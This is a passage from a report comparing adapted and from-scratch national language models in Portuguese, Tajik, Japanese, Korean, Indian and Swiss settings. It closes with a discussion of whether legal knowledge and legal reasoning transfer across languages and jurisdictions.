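Curió scored 12.2 points higher than the from-scratch model, which had trained on twice as many Portuguese tokens. Training TinyLlama on the 120 billion Portuguese tokens raised its score by 9.7 points, while training it on another trillion English tokens raised it by 3.5.

More surprisingly, the English model did better in Portuguese than the model trained only on Portuguese. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this. Seven of the 14 are translations from other datasets, such as film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and depend little on knowledge of Brazil or Portugal. Every task also includes worked examples in the prompt, so a model that has not yet learned to use such examples will do badly however good its Portuguese is.

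Scores on some of the Portuguese tests also rise very slowly during training. *Tucano 2 Cool* tracked the scores of SmolLM3, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, during training. On some tests, scores took 755 billion to more than a trillion tokens to rise 5 percent above their baseline. These tests included two sets of Brazilian university entrance questions that are also in Poeta. Portuguese was only a small part of SmolLM3's training text, so a Portuguese model might improve sooner. Still, 240 billion tokens may have been too few for the from-scratch model's scores to reflect what it had learned.

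The comparison also favours adaptation because Curió's total training, including the English stage, used 1.12 trillion tokens, 4.7 times as many as the from-scratch model's. That difference doesn't matter to a developer who already has TinyLlama, but it means the result is little evidence of which method would do better with equal total computation. The from-scratch model also started at ten times Curió's learning rate, and its scores varied considerably during training. A faulty run probably doesn't explain the gap, however, because Tucano, another Portuguese model of the same size, also scored 14.9 after training from scratch on 250 billion tokens.

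### Why the experiments disagree

The three comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Longpre and colleagues | Almeida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the base model | English | 420 languages | English |
| Model size | 50 million to 5.5 billion parameters | 2 billion in the main comparison | 1.1 billion |
| Base model's training tokens per parameter | 20 | about 500 | about 900 |
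| Most target-language tokens used from scratch | 110 billion | more than 283 billion | 240 billion, in two passes |
| Measure of success | mainly loss | loss | tasks |
| Better method | adaptation throughout | adaptation at first, then training from scratch | adaptation |

Training length explains much of the disagreement between the two loss experiments. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 2-billion-parameter model in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would have stopped after 40 billion tokens, whereas the earliest crossover Longpre and colleagues measured at that size was at 144 billion. Zheng's team thought closing the gap might take several orders of magnitude more training, but they were extrapolating from short runs, and Longpre's longer runs are better evidence on this point.

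The base models may matter as well. A base already trained on 14 billion tokens of Japanese has some of the vocabulary and grammar, unlike one trained only on English. But a base can be useful without having trained on the target language. Curió is one example. *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* also found that, in languages with little text, adapted multilingual encoders did clearly better than encoders trained from random parameters, even when the original pretraining didn't include the target language. Having a related language there helped but wasn't necessary.

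The effect of distance between languages is less clear. French benefited more than Chinese from an English base, but with the multilingual base, the adapted model kept its lead longest in Chinese. English and Chinese interfered with each other when a model learned both at once, yet starting from an English base greatly reduced the training needed for Chinese. These last two results are compatible because the adapted Chinese model could overwrite its English, while a bilingual model has to keep both languages.

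The Portuguese result is the hardest to reconcile with the crossover formula. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two versions of the formula put the crossover at about 130 to 140 billion tokens. A from-scratch model trained on 240 billion tokens should therefore predict Portuguese better than one adapted with 120 billion, but in the experiment it did much worse on tasks. Repetition may explain some of this, since half of the 240 billion tokens were a second pass through the same text. Another possibility is that the from-scratch model did predict Portuguese better but was still worse at answering questions.

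### Lower loss without better answers

An experiment in Tajik, a language related to Persian and written in Cyrillic, shows how far loss and ability can diverge. In *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B*, Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues (2026) adapted several sizes of Qwen 3 and measured loss on 488 Tajik passages and accuracy on 900 four-option questions about short passages. The models share a tokenizer, so their losses are comparable. The "small adapter" in the table is a light form of LoRA training, and the other adapted models went through continued pretraining on more text.

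| Model | Tajik loss | Reading comprehension (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 2.74 | 57.9 |
| with a small adapter | 2.13 | 58.0 |
| with continued pretraining on books | 1.83 | 65.3 |
| with continued pretraining on books, news and Wikipedia | 1.58 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 3 base, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.83 | 30.0 |
| with continued pretraining and training on chat examples | 1.95 | 30.9 |

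The small adapter lowered the larger model's loss by 0.60 without improving its comprehension. The gap between prediction and comprehension was even clearer across model sizes. After adaptation, the 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted Tajik nearly as well as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on books, but its answers to questions were still little better than guesses. It wrote fluent Tajik but named Dushanbe, Tajikistan's capital, as the capital of Japan.

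Saidzoda and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss by learning word forms and common phrases, but that answering questions also requires connecting Tajik words to knowledge already in the model, and the smaller model had less of it. They stress that their comparison was not controlled, because the models also differed in training text and method. However, the controlled Basque experiment in the previous section is consistent with their explanation, since leaving out English hurt Llama 2's test scores much more than its predictions.

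This weakens the case for switching to training from scratch at the crossover. A model trained only on Portuguese must learn arithmetic and reasoning from Portuguese text, while an adapted model can retain them from its earlier training. The from-scratch model could therefore reach a lower loss but still have weaker general skills. It might also have better local knowledge, which the base model had less chance to learn. Longpre and colleagues measured only loss, so their thresholds show when a from-scratch model becomes better at predicting text. A country that wants correct answers would need to test both models on questions before switching.

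## Japanese and other national models compared after release

Japan is the best place to run such a test because its companies and universities have released many models, some adapted from Llama or Qwen and others trained from scratch, and researchers there have written several question sets about the country. The released models differ in many ways besides their starting parameters, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about causes than the controlled experiments do. But most are larger than the models in those experiments, and the tests cover local knowledge, which the experiments hardly measured.

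### Six Japanese models

Takase and Honda compared four adapted models with the models they were adapted from, and also tested two that Japanese developers had trained from scratch. MGSM (arithmetic) and MMLU-ProX (exam questions) test general skills, using questions translated into Japanese. The other three tests are about Japan. NIILC contains encyclopedic questions, JAQKET is a quiz, and the third consists of the questions on Japanese culture from JMMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in Japanese.

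| Model | Arithmetic | Exam questions | NIILC | JMMLU (culture) | JAQKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.2 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 71.6 | 27.5 |
| Swallow, adapted from it | 60.0 | 36.2 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 base model, 32 billion | 82.4 | 51.0 | 35.4 | 84.3 | 48.4 |
| Bakeneko, adapted from it | 84.0 | 64.9 | 32.3 | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 tuned model, 32 billion | 76.0 | 61.2 | 26.8 | 84.3 | 49.9 |
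| ABEJA, adapted from it | 32.8 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 70.5 |
| ELYZA, adapted from it | 69.2 | 62.9 | 36.2 | 87.3 | 61.7 |
| Sarashina 2.2, 3 billion, from scratch | 60.4 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 81.9 | 68.2 |
| LLM-jp-3.1, 13 billion, from scratch | 66.0 | 28.5 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 69.4 |

In Japanese, Swallow more than doubled Llama's quiz score and scored 6.8 points higher in arithmetic. Its English scores fell by only 2 points in arithmetic and half a point on the exam questions, but the Japanese training did more harm to its performance in other languages. When Takase and Honda gave both models arithmetic problems in Thai and had them reason in English, Llama solved 67.6 percent and Swallow 50.4 percent. In Telugu, Bengali and Swahili, Swallow scored 13 to 18 points lower than Llama.

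Sarashina has less than a tenth of the parameters of the tuned Qwen model, yet it did far better on NIILC and the quiz and only slightly worse on the JMMLU questions. Qwen did better in general skills, answering twice as many exam questions correctly.

ABEJA's model could still do arithmetic, and failed only when it wrote out its working in Japanese. It gained 20.6 points on the quiz, but its score on arithmetic in Japanese fell from 76.0 to 32.8. Each prompt in that test began with six worked examples whose solutions were in Japanese. When Takase and Honda kept the problems in Japanese but wrote the example solutions in English, ABEJA scored 83.2 percent, compared with 71.2 for the Qwen model it came from, so it could still read the problems. Working in Japanese also caused it to fail on English problems, where its score dropped from 90.8 to 39.2.

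Some of these failures may come from how the models formatted their answers rather than from wrong arithmetic. With solutions in English, ELYZA solved 86.0 percent of the problems in Spanish but only 61.6 percent of the same problems in English. Poor arithmetic cannot easily explain that gap, but a scoring program that missed some of ELYZA's answers could. In either case, a developer who tested only knowledge of Japan would have released ABEJA without noticing the problem.

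### What rises with total training and what rises with Japanese training

Takase and Honda plotted scores against training compute, measured as parameters multiplied by tokens, for the models above and additional sizes of Qwen, Sarashina and LLM-jp. Scores for general skills followed the logarithm of total compute, and adapted models lay near the same line as the others.

On the three tests about Japan, the adapted models scored well above what their total training computation would predict. When Takase and Honda counted only the computation used to train on Japanese, including the Japanese text in the base model's original training, the scores were in line with the prediction. They conclude that a model's knowledge of Japan depends on how much computation a developer uses to train it on Japanese, whether at the start of training or later.

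Individually, the adapted models fit this account fairly well. In the next table, the score is the average of the three tests about Japan, and the token counts cover only Japanese text. Takase and Honda estimated the counts for the base models.

| Adapted model | Tokens in the base model's training | Tokens added | Increase | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow | 274 billion | 210 billion | 77% | 43.3 | 69.8 |
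| ABEJA | 144 billion | 70 billion | 49% | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| ELYZA | 144 billion | 20 billion | 14% | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| Bakeneko | 144 billion | 18 billion | 13% | 56.0 | 55.7 |

The more Japanese text a developer added, relative to what the base model had already seen, the larger the gain.

Total computation does not fully explain general skills, though. Swallow's Japanese training added only about 1.4 percent to the computation behind Llama, yet its score on the Japanese exam questions rose by 7.5 points while its English score stayed the same. The Japanese training, or the tuning that followed it, apparently helped the model use in Japanese the skills it already had in English.

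### Whether adaptation saves money

Takase and Honda draw a stronger conclusion from their plots: that adapting a model has no cost advantage over training one from scratch, even for knowledge of the target culture. This is true only if someone has to pay for the base model's Japanese training. Suppose that knowledge of Japan depends on N × (D₁ + D₂), where N is the number of parameters, D₁ the Japanese tokens in the base model's training and D₂ the Japanese tokens added later. A developer who trains from scratch pays for all of it. One who downloads the base model pays only for N × D₂, and saves

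saving = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

of the computation spent on Japanese. For Swallow, that is 274 / 484, or 57 percent. So even if Takase and Honda's result is exactly right, Swallow's developers got more than half of their Japanese training free.

Swallow's developers also did not have to run the English training, which Meta had already done for Llama. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training on Swallow's 210 billion Japanese tokens took about 1.0 × 10²² operations, plus whatever the developers used for replay. Sarashina and LLM-jp each took about 2.0 × 10²³ in all languages, if Takase and Honda's estimates of their Japanese shares are right. Swallow's developers therefore used about a twentieth as much computation, and their model scored slightly higher on the tests about Japan (69.8, against 67.4 for Sarashina and 67.1 for LLM-jp). If Llama's own training is included,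 at about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, Swallow took the most computation of the three.

Takase and Honda's other finding, that scores on Japanese arithmetic rise with total computation, also favours adaptation. Most of the computation behind Llama and Qwen went into English, so the finding implies that skills learned in English carry over to Japanese. A Japanese developer who adapts Llama starts with a model that already has those skills, while one who starts from random parameters has to train them in. Sarashina's and LLM-jp's developers both did so by training mostly on English.

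Takase and Honda's argument is stronger for languages with very little text in the base model's training data. D₁ is then close to zero, so starting from the base model barely reduces the training needed for local knowledge, although it still provides general skills. Their result also means that a country cannot rely on larger English-dominant models to learn more about it unless their developers also train on more text in its language.

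Their own scores, however, suggest that Japanese text may improve an adapted model more than they claim. Among the four models in the first table that are tuned but not adapted (Llama, the tuned Qwen, Sarashina and LLM-jp), each doubling of the computation used on Japanese is associated with about 11 more points on the tests about Japan. On that trend, extra training should have added about 9 points to Swallow's score and about 6 to ABEJA's, but the two models gained 27 and 14. Their developers may have used better text than the base model was trained on, or models may best retain what they were trained on last. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these scores do not support the claim that a Japanese token is equally useful at any stage of training.

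The fits are loose, with a straight line accounting for 57 percent of the variation in knowledge of Japan and 60 percent of the variation in general skills. The study covers one language and compares models of up to 32 billion parameters without controlling for other differences between them. Within each family, larger models use more training computation in every language, so only differences between families can separate the effect of Japanese training from that of training in general. Takase and Honda expect the pattern to hold for other languages and larger models, but they have not tested either.

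### The same pattern in 2024 and 2026

An earlier study with more models and tests found much the same. Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, tested 35 Japanese, English and multilingual models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. Models that did well on an English test usually did well on its Japanese counterpart, with correlations of 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for program code. Scores on the encyclopedic questions of NIILC correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests.

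Saito and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few composite scores that preserve most of the differences between models. The main composite drew about equally on nearly all the tests and accounted for 65 percent of the variation. It correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the computation spent on English. A separate composite drew mainly on knowledge of Japan and translation from English into Japanese, and accounted for 15 percent of the variation. It correlated at 0.78 with computation spent on Japanese and at 0.16 with computation spent on English.

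The two composites also appeared when the researchers analysed only the 20 models trained from scratch, so they are not a by-product of adaptation. But the study cannot show that English in particular builds general skill. The main composite correlated slightly more strongly with total computation (0.94) than with English computation, and the two amounts of computation are nearly the same for most of these models.

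Newer work by the Swallow team, at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, comes closer to a controlled comparison. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that starts from the same base as Alibaba's Qwen 3 assistant. The team trained it on 200 billion tokens, nearly half of them Japanese web text, then tuned it. It scored 4.6 points higher than Alibaba's assistant on JamC-QA, a test of knowledge about Japan, but its English average was no better.

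The team tested the model after each stage of training. The model's scores on JamC-QA and translation hardly changed after continued pretraining ended. Tuning on worked examples mainly raised exam and science scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, mainly raised scores on the hardest science, mathematics and programming tests. The division between local knowledge and general skill therefore also appears between the training stages of a single model.

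Adapting OpenAI's open models gave larger gains. In *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), the Swallow LLM team trained them further on 400 billion tokens of Japanese, English, mathematics and code. Scores on JamC-QA rose by 13.0 points for the 20-billion-parameter model and 11.4 for the 120-billion one, and nearly all the other Japanese scores rose or stayed level. Scores on an American mathematics competition rose by 23.3 and 15.0 points respectively. The larger model lost 8.6 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science in English. The team suspected its test settings but had not found the cause. Because OpenAI released only tuned versions of these models, the team had to mix examples of step-by-step reasoning into the training data to preserve that skill.

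Olmo 3, an American model, offers a contrast because its developers did not target Japanese. The Swallow LLM team found that the 32-billion-parameter version did relatively well on Japanese mathematics and programming but worse on JamC-QA and translation into Japanese, as one would expect if English training builds skills but teaches little about Japan. A puzzling finding in the same comparison suggests that different tests of knowledge about Japan can give different results. A reasoning version of Bakeneko did well on JamC-QA after only 18 billion tokens of continued pretraining, although the same amount had not improved its sibling's scores on Takase and Honda's tests.

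Even developers who train from scratch have moved towards English. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), which runs the LLM-jp consortium, reports in *Release of New Japanese LLMs* that it collected 17.8 trillion tokens of English and 0.7 trillion of Japanese for its newest models, LLM-jp-4. Japanese made up under 4 percent of that text, compared with an estimated 36 percent for the previous generation. NII trained on a sample of about 10.5 trillion tokens, using weights chosen by experiment, so the share of Japanese in training may have been higher. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades out of ten, LLM-jp-4 scored 7.5 to 7.8 in Japanese. GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 7.3.

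Such tests are of limited use for comparisons with stronger commercial models. In 2025 the Swallow LLM team found that GPT-5 scored close to the maximum on all six of the Japanese tasks it charted. On the Japanese version of MT-Bench, the larger GPT-OSS Swallow scored 0.916 out of 1, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 0.906 and GPT-5.1 at 0.897. However, the team says this test can hardly distinguish between the best models any more, so the result is not evidence that an adapted open model has overtaken the commercial ones.

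### India, Korea and Switzerland

India has the clearest independent test of a national model against foreign ones. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,471 short questions about Indian history, law, sport and other subjects, written mostly from textbooks and exam guides and translated into 19 Indian languages. One of the six was the 30-billion-parameter model of Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru that trains on Indian-language text. In English, Sarvam's model answered 48.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2 percent for Google's Gemma 4, an open model of about the same size, and 86.9 percent for Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash.

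Sarvam also trailed Gemma 4 in Indian languages. Its average score, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, was about 39 percent in Hindi and 33 percent in Tamil, compared with 66.9 and 56.9 percent for Gemma 4. Law was one of Sarvam's weakest subjects, at 31.2 percent in English and 28.3 percent in Hindi.

Part of this gap may come from how the questions were written and graded. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and checked the questions, so its score is probably too high. An older Gemma model graded the answers and may have favoured Gemma 4. But when Jain and colleagues instead searched each English answer for the exact words of the correct one, Sarvam was still 10 points behind Gemma 4. Sarvam therefore probably does rank below Gemma 4, at least in English.

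Another test measured a general skill, turning plain-language questions into database queries. *IndicDBBench* (2026) compares each model's accuracy in English with its average in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model lost 7.0 points, about as much as two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna (6.5) and GPT-5.4 Mini (6.1), and much less than the older Gemma 3 (18.6). But Sarvam's model scored only 20.0 percent in English, so it lost more than a third of its score despite its training on Indian languages.

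Indian developers' own results are hard to compare. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the main developers have not adopted any common test in Indian languages. IndicParam, a test that looks independent, has authors from BharatGen, which developed one of the models it covers.

South Korea has made its national models compete. In August 2026 the science ministry cut the field from four teams to three (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). Part of the scoring used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, mathematics and other skills. Edaily gives the four models' index scores as 47, 37, 35 and 31. Motif 3 scored highest, ranking tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The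 ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif because it rated the model lower for practical usefulness.

The ministry's tests show little about how well the models know Korea. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, a Korean news article on the detailed scores, that the four teams averaged 9.48 of 25 points for the global index and 13.05 of 15 for a test by a national agency. Korean was only one of seven parts of the agency's test, alongside subjects such as mathematics and safety. The best team scored just 0.35 points above the average on that test, which was too easy to separate the models from one another, let alone from the best American ones.

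Korean developers have published their own comparisons. Upstage, one of the three remaining teams, reports in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that its model had the highest average score on a set of Korean tests. But the only closed models in the comparison were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both small and cheap.

Two independent studies found weaknesses in the Korean models. In one, in December 2025, a team at Sogang University gave five Korean and five foreign models 50 difficult mathematics problems from Korean, Indian and Japanese university exams. Most of the Korean models scored only in the 20s, according to Asia Business Daily. The models have improved since then, and the ministry says the gap with the world's best has narrowed.

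The other study, *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), examined why Korean models fail. Three of them answered 7,340 Korean exam questions and gave 5,808 wrong answers, about a quarter of the total. On questions that require only recalling a fact, 70 percent of the errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge. On questions that require applying a rule to a case, the models misapplied a known rule about as often as they lacked the right one.

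Kim and colleagues then wrote 287 harder questions that require the same knowledge as existing ones but more judgement in applying it. The share of errors due to misapplied knowledge rose from 37 to 77 percent, and the models still made such errors when the prompt supplied the knowledge. The team kept only questions that a weaker model got wrong, so the set is deliberately difficult. Still, the result suggests that training on more Korean text would fix only some of these models' failures, since applying a rule is mostly a general skill.

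Switzerland's results fit the Japanese pattern better. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers' own report, puts the 8-billion-parameter model 13 points behind Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen 3.5 on tests of knowledge in English, but only two or three points behind on multilingual and cultural tests. Training on many languages seems to have closed most of the gap on those tests. The 70-billion-parameter version also trails the strongest open models.

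### Reasons other than accuracy

A government may want a domestic model even if a foreign one answers better. Gordon writes in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (2026) that European countries mainly want to keep personal data at home, Asian and Middle Eastern ones want to build a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. Sarvam's co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, warns in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) that Indians' questions to foreign services leave the country as data and improve the foreign models. An adapted open model meets several of these aims, because a ministry can run it on its own computers and nobody can withdraw a copy it has downloaded. It can also be cheap. A Hong Kong company told Gordon it had trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. Adaptation does less for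 a country that wants to control all the training text or to have engineers who can build a model without foreign help. Korea's expert judges allotted 15 of their 35 points to wider impact and contribution, and separately checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence.

### Fitting these results to the controlled experiments

The controlled experiments seemed to disagree about whether an adapted model keeps its lead. The Japanese results suggest that this is partly because the teams measured different things. The Portuguese experiment used tasks that depended mainly on general skills. If those skills depend on total computation, the adapted model's win is expected, because it had received 4.7 times as much training in total.

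The experiments by Zheng's and Longpre's teams measured loss, which reflects a mix of general skill, local knowledge, and much spelling and grammar. A base model helps with whatever its languages share with the new one, and a model learns most of that early in training. The rest is increasingly specific to the new language and its country, and English text contains little of it. This could explain why the adapted models led at first in both experiments and why the from-scratch models overtook them in the longer one, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

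Longpre's crossover rule favours adaptation at Swallow's size and amount of text, and it is also consistent with the decisions to train Sarashina and LLM-jp from scratch. At Sarashina's 3 billion parameters, the rule favours adaptation only up to a limit of between 220 and 270 billion Japanese tokens, and Sarashina had 2.3 trillion. At LLM-jp's 13 billion parameters, the limit is between 500 and 700 billion, and LLM-jp had 911 billion. However, the rule comes from a different base model and from single-language training, while Sarashina and LLM-jp were also trained on a great deal of English.

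The two kinds of evidence leave open whether a model that starts from English learns facts about Japan faster than one trained from scratch. Takase and Honda's plots suggest that it does not, while the size of Swallow's and ABEJA's gains suggests that it might. A team could test this by training two copies of one architecture on the same Japanese text, one starting from Llama's parameters and the other from random ones, and giving both the JAQKET quiz at intervals. If their scores rose at the same rate, the free base model would still be useful for its general skills and the Japanese it had already learned, but a country would need as much training to add further local knowledge as it would with a model built from scratch.

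## What can transfer between legal systems

Results from the Japanese models suggest that general skills carry over from English, while knowledge of a country depends more on training in its language. Legal questions require both. A reliable legal answer also has other parts, and an English-dominant model may get some right and others wrong.

### One purchase under three laws

The same facts can lead to different results in different legal systems. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys an online membership and then regrets it. In China, the contract may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it, meaning approves it after the purchase. In California, the contract may be voidable, meaning the minor can keep or cancel it. In Germany, the minor's legal representative, usually a parent, may have to consent beforehand or approve the purchase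 afterwards.

If nobody does anything, the Californian contract stays in force because the minor has not cancelled it, while the Chinese and German contracts have no effect because the responsible adult has not approved them.

To answer the teenager well, a model needs to know the language well enough to understand the question and reply. It also needs to know the relevant legal rule and have enough legal reasoning skill to apply it to the purchase. It should name the authority, the statute or court decision that makes the rule law, so that someone can check the answer. It also has to recognise which country's law applies, even if the teenager hasn't mentioned the country.

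A model trained on older text could state a legal rule correctly but cite a law that is no longer in force. Under Article 145 of the National People's Congress' *General Provisions of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), for example, a contract that purely benefited a minor was valid, which might have covered a free membership but not a paid one. China's Civil Code, adopted in 2020, replaced that law but kept the rule.

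A government that expects an English-dominant model to handle its own law is relying on five premises:

1. The model reads and writes our language well.
2. It can apply a legal rule to facts, whichever country the rule comes from.
3. It has learned our rules, or ours match the ones it has learned.
4. It can cite the statute or court decision behind each rule.
5. It recognises when our law governs the question.

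A good answer needs all five premises to hold. If each held for 90 percent of questions, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59 percent. The true figure would probably be higher, because the failures overlap. A model trained on little text from a country will tend to lack both that country's rules and its citations.

### The same law in several languages

The premise about language is well supported for widely spoken languages, in which the leading models of 2025 scored nearly as well on general exams as they did in English. However, a fluent translation can mislead, because the obvious translation of some legal terms has a different legal effect.

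The word "guardian" has different meanings in Chinese and Californian law. Chinese law makes parents the guardians of their minor children, while in California a guardian is normally someone else, whom a court appoints. A Californian who reads that a "guardian" must ratify a child's purchase under Chinese law might conclude that a child living with their parents has no guardian. "Contract" also has different meanings in German and English law. In Germany a gift is a kind of contract, although the recipient gives nothing in return. English law generally does not treat a promise of a gift as a contract, because it requires each side to provide something.

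An English translation may lack legal force. The English version of the National People's Congress's *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) carries a note that it is for reference only and that the Chinese text prevails. A model could learn a Chinese rule from this translation, but a lawyer would still have to check the original.

European Union law avoids much of this difficulty, because the EU publishes the same laws in its official languages and gives each version equal force. Researchers can therefore change the language and keep the law the same. For *MultiEURLEX*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos (2021) collected 65,000 EU laws in up to 23 languages, with topic labels from the EU's publications office. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, to choose each law's topics from a list of 567. If a law has five correct topics, the score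 is the percentage of the model's top five choices that are correct.

| Labelled laws used for training | English | Greek | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, adjusting the whole model | 67.4 | 33.3 | 49.3 |
| English only, adjusting mainly small added layers | 67.3 | 46.1 | 56.1 |
| All 23 languages, adjusting mainly small added layers | 67.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

The laws were the same, so the drop outside English came from the language. Part of the drop came from the training method, since fine-tuning the whole model on English erased some of what it had learned about other languages. Training small added layers and freezing most of the original model raised the average by 6.8 points. Shared words and numbers, such as the reference number of an earlier regulation, explain only some of the transfer. When Chalkidis and colleagues removed digits and common English words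 from the test documents, the average outside English fell from 56.1 to 51.5.

Broad topics transferred between languages better than narrow ones. When the whole model was fine-tuned on English, its average score across languages was 7.5 points below its English score with 21 broad topics and 20 points below with the full set of 7,390. This is discouraging for legal advice, which usually depends on fine distinctions. Machine translation can help. In *Realistic Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Legal Topic Classification*, Xenouleas, Tsoukara and colleagues (2022) found that methods based on it did far better than training a multilingual model on one language and using it in another.

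Switzerland allows a similar test with court decisions, because its Federal Supreme Court works in German, French and Italian. *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022) used 85,000 of its cases. XLM-RoBERTa predicted from the facts of each case whether the court would approve or dismiss the appeal. The court dismisses about 80 percent of appeals, so the researchers averaged the model's scores for the two outcomes. Random guesses in the same proportions would score about 50.

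| Cases used for training | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| All three languages | 68.9 | 71.1 | 68.9 |
| The other two languages only | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| All three, plus machine translations of every case | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

The model predicted cases in Italian better after training on 57,000 cases in German and French than after training on about 3,000 in Italian. When a small language community shares its law with a larger one, training on text in the larger language can therefore help more than training on the little text available in the smaller one. For German and French, which had plenty of cases, the model scored about ten points lower when its training data included no cases in the test language.

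Both studies show that a model can learn about a law in one language and use some of that knowledge in another. They used encoders much weaker than today's generative models, so the language gaps are probably smaller now. Choosing a topic or predicting an outcome is also easier than explaining the law.

### Whether legal reasoning carries over

Applying a rule to facts resembles the other general skills that carry over from English, so the premise that legal reasoning transfers is plausible. The main objection is that lawyers in different traditions reason from different materials. A model trained on American cases might look for a precedent when a German court would begin with the civil code, or treat a court's decision as binding when it is only persuasive. A model can also learn a rule and still apply it badly, as the Korean exam results showed.

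One skill that seems to carry over is answering only from the documents supplied. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score other models' answers and can guide their training. The reward models learned to prefer answers that the documents support, and refusals when the documents are insufficient. The legal examples came from the criminal law of Victoria, an Australian state, yet performance on questions about American housing statutes improved by 16.2 points. Franzone and colleagues call the ability "partly transferable". Because the documents in such a test contain the rule, the result supports the premise that reasoning can transfer, but does not show that a model has learned any American housing law.

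A way of breaking down a legal problem may carry over too. *From Query to Counsel* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models that was trained only on Chinese legal consultations but did better than both general and legal models on English questions about legal rules. However, the test used samples of only 50 questions, and the underlying models may already have learned the relevant English-language law. In that case, the Chinese training could have helped the system use rules it had learned elsewhere.

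Transfer is easier when the rules are alike. Siddig and Georges (2026), in *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained nine small encoders on Germany's road traffic regulations, then tested them on driving-theory questions from Austria and Ireland. All nine improved on the Austrian questions, by 4 to 16 points. The largest gain on the Irish questions was 8 points, and one encoder got worse. German rules overlap more with Austria's than with those of Ireland, where people drive on the left.

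Siddig and Georges conclude that differences in language were a greater barrier than differences in traffic law. When they trained encoders on German text and tested them on English questions about the same regulations, three of the eight encoders they list did no better than before this training. However, language models had written those English questions, while the Austrian and Irish questions came from driving-theory collections, so the two barriers are hard to compare. European traffic rules are also unusually similar, so the conclusion may not hold for inheritance or tenancy law.

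Court decisions from a more distant legal system helped much less. Niklaus and colleagues translated about 30,000 decisions of India's Supreme Court into German, French and Italian, and trained XLM-RoBERTa on these alone. The model scored 49.3 on Swiss appeals, no better than guessing. Adding the Indian cases to the Swiss cases and their translations raised the average from 71.3 to 72.0, a gain about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

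The failure may be due to differences between Indian and Swiss law, but it could also be because Indian appeals often combine several petitions or because the model received them only in machine translation. Transfer can also fail between areas of law within one country. A model trained only on Swiss private-law disputes scored 45.5 on criminal cases from the same court, with wide variation between languages. A change of subject can therefore block transfer as thoroughly as a change of country.

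Niklaus and colleagues attribute the small gain from the Indian cases mainly to having more cases, whatever their origin. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) instead concludes from earlier work that similar vocabulary and jurisdiction matter more than the amount of text. The Swiss results fit both views, because foreign cases helped slightly when the model also had Swiss ones, but 96,000 translated documents could not replace the Swiss cases.

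### One language and three cities

A model cannot deduce a rule that a legislature could have written differently. For example, California gives landlords 21 days to return a tenant's deposit, and a model can only guess that number if it wasn't in the training text. Whether a model has learned a country's rules therefore depends on what its training text contained. Researchers can test for this knowledge by asking about different legal systems in the same language.

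Such a test is hard to make fair because legal systems organise their rules differently. California has a Family Code, while a family dispute in London may involve the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 or the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973, so comparing how well a model knows "the family statute" in each place would make little sense. Comparative lawyers often use functionalism, which starts from a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. For example, a lawyer would ask when a separated parent can see a child, then look for the relevant law in each place. Yang and colleagues matched their Chinese, Californian and German rules in the same way.

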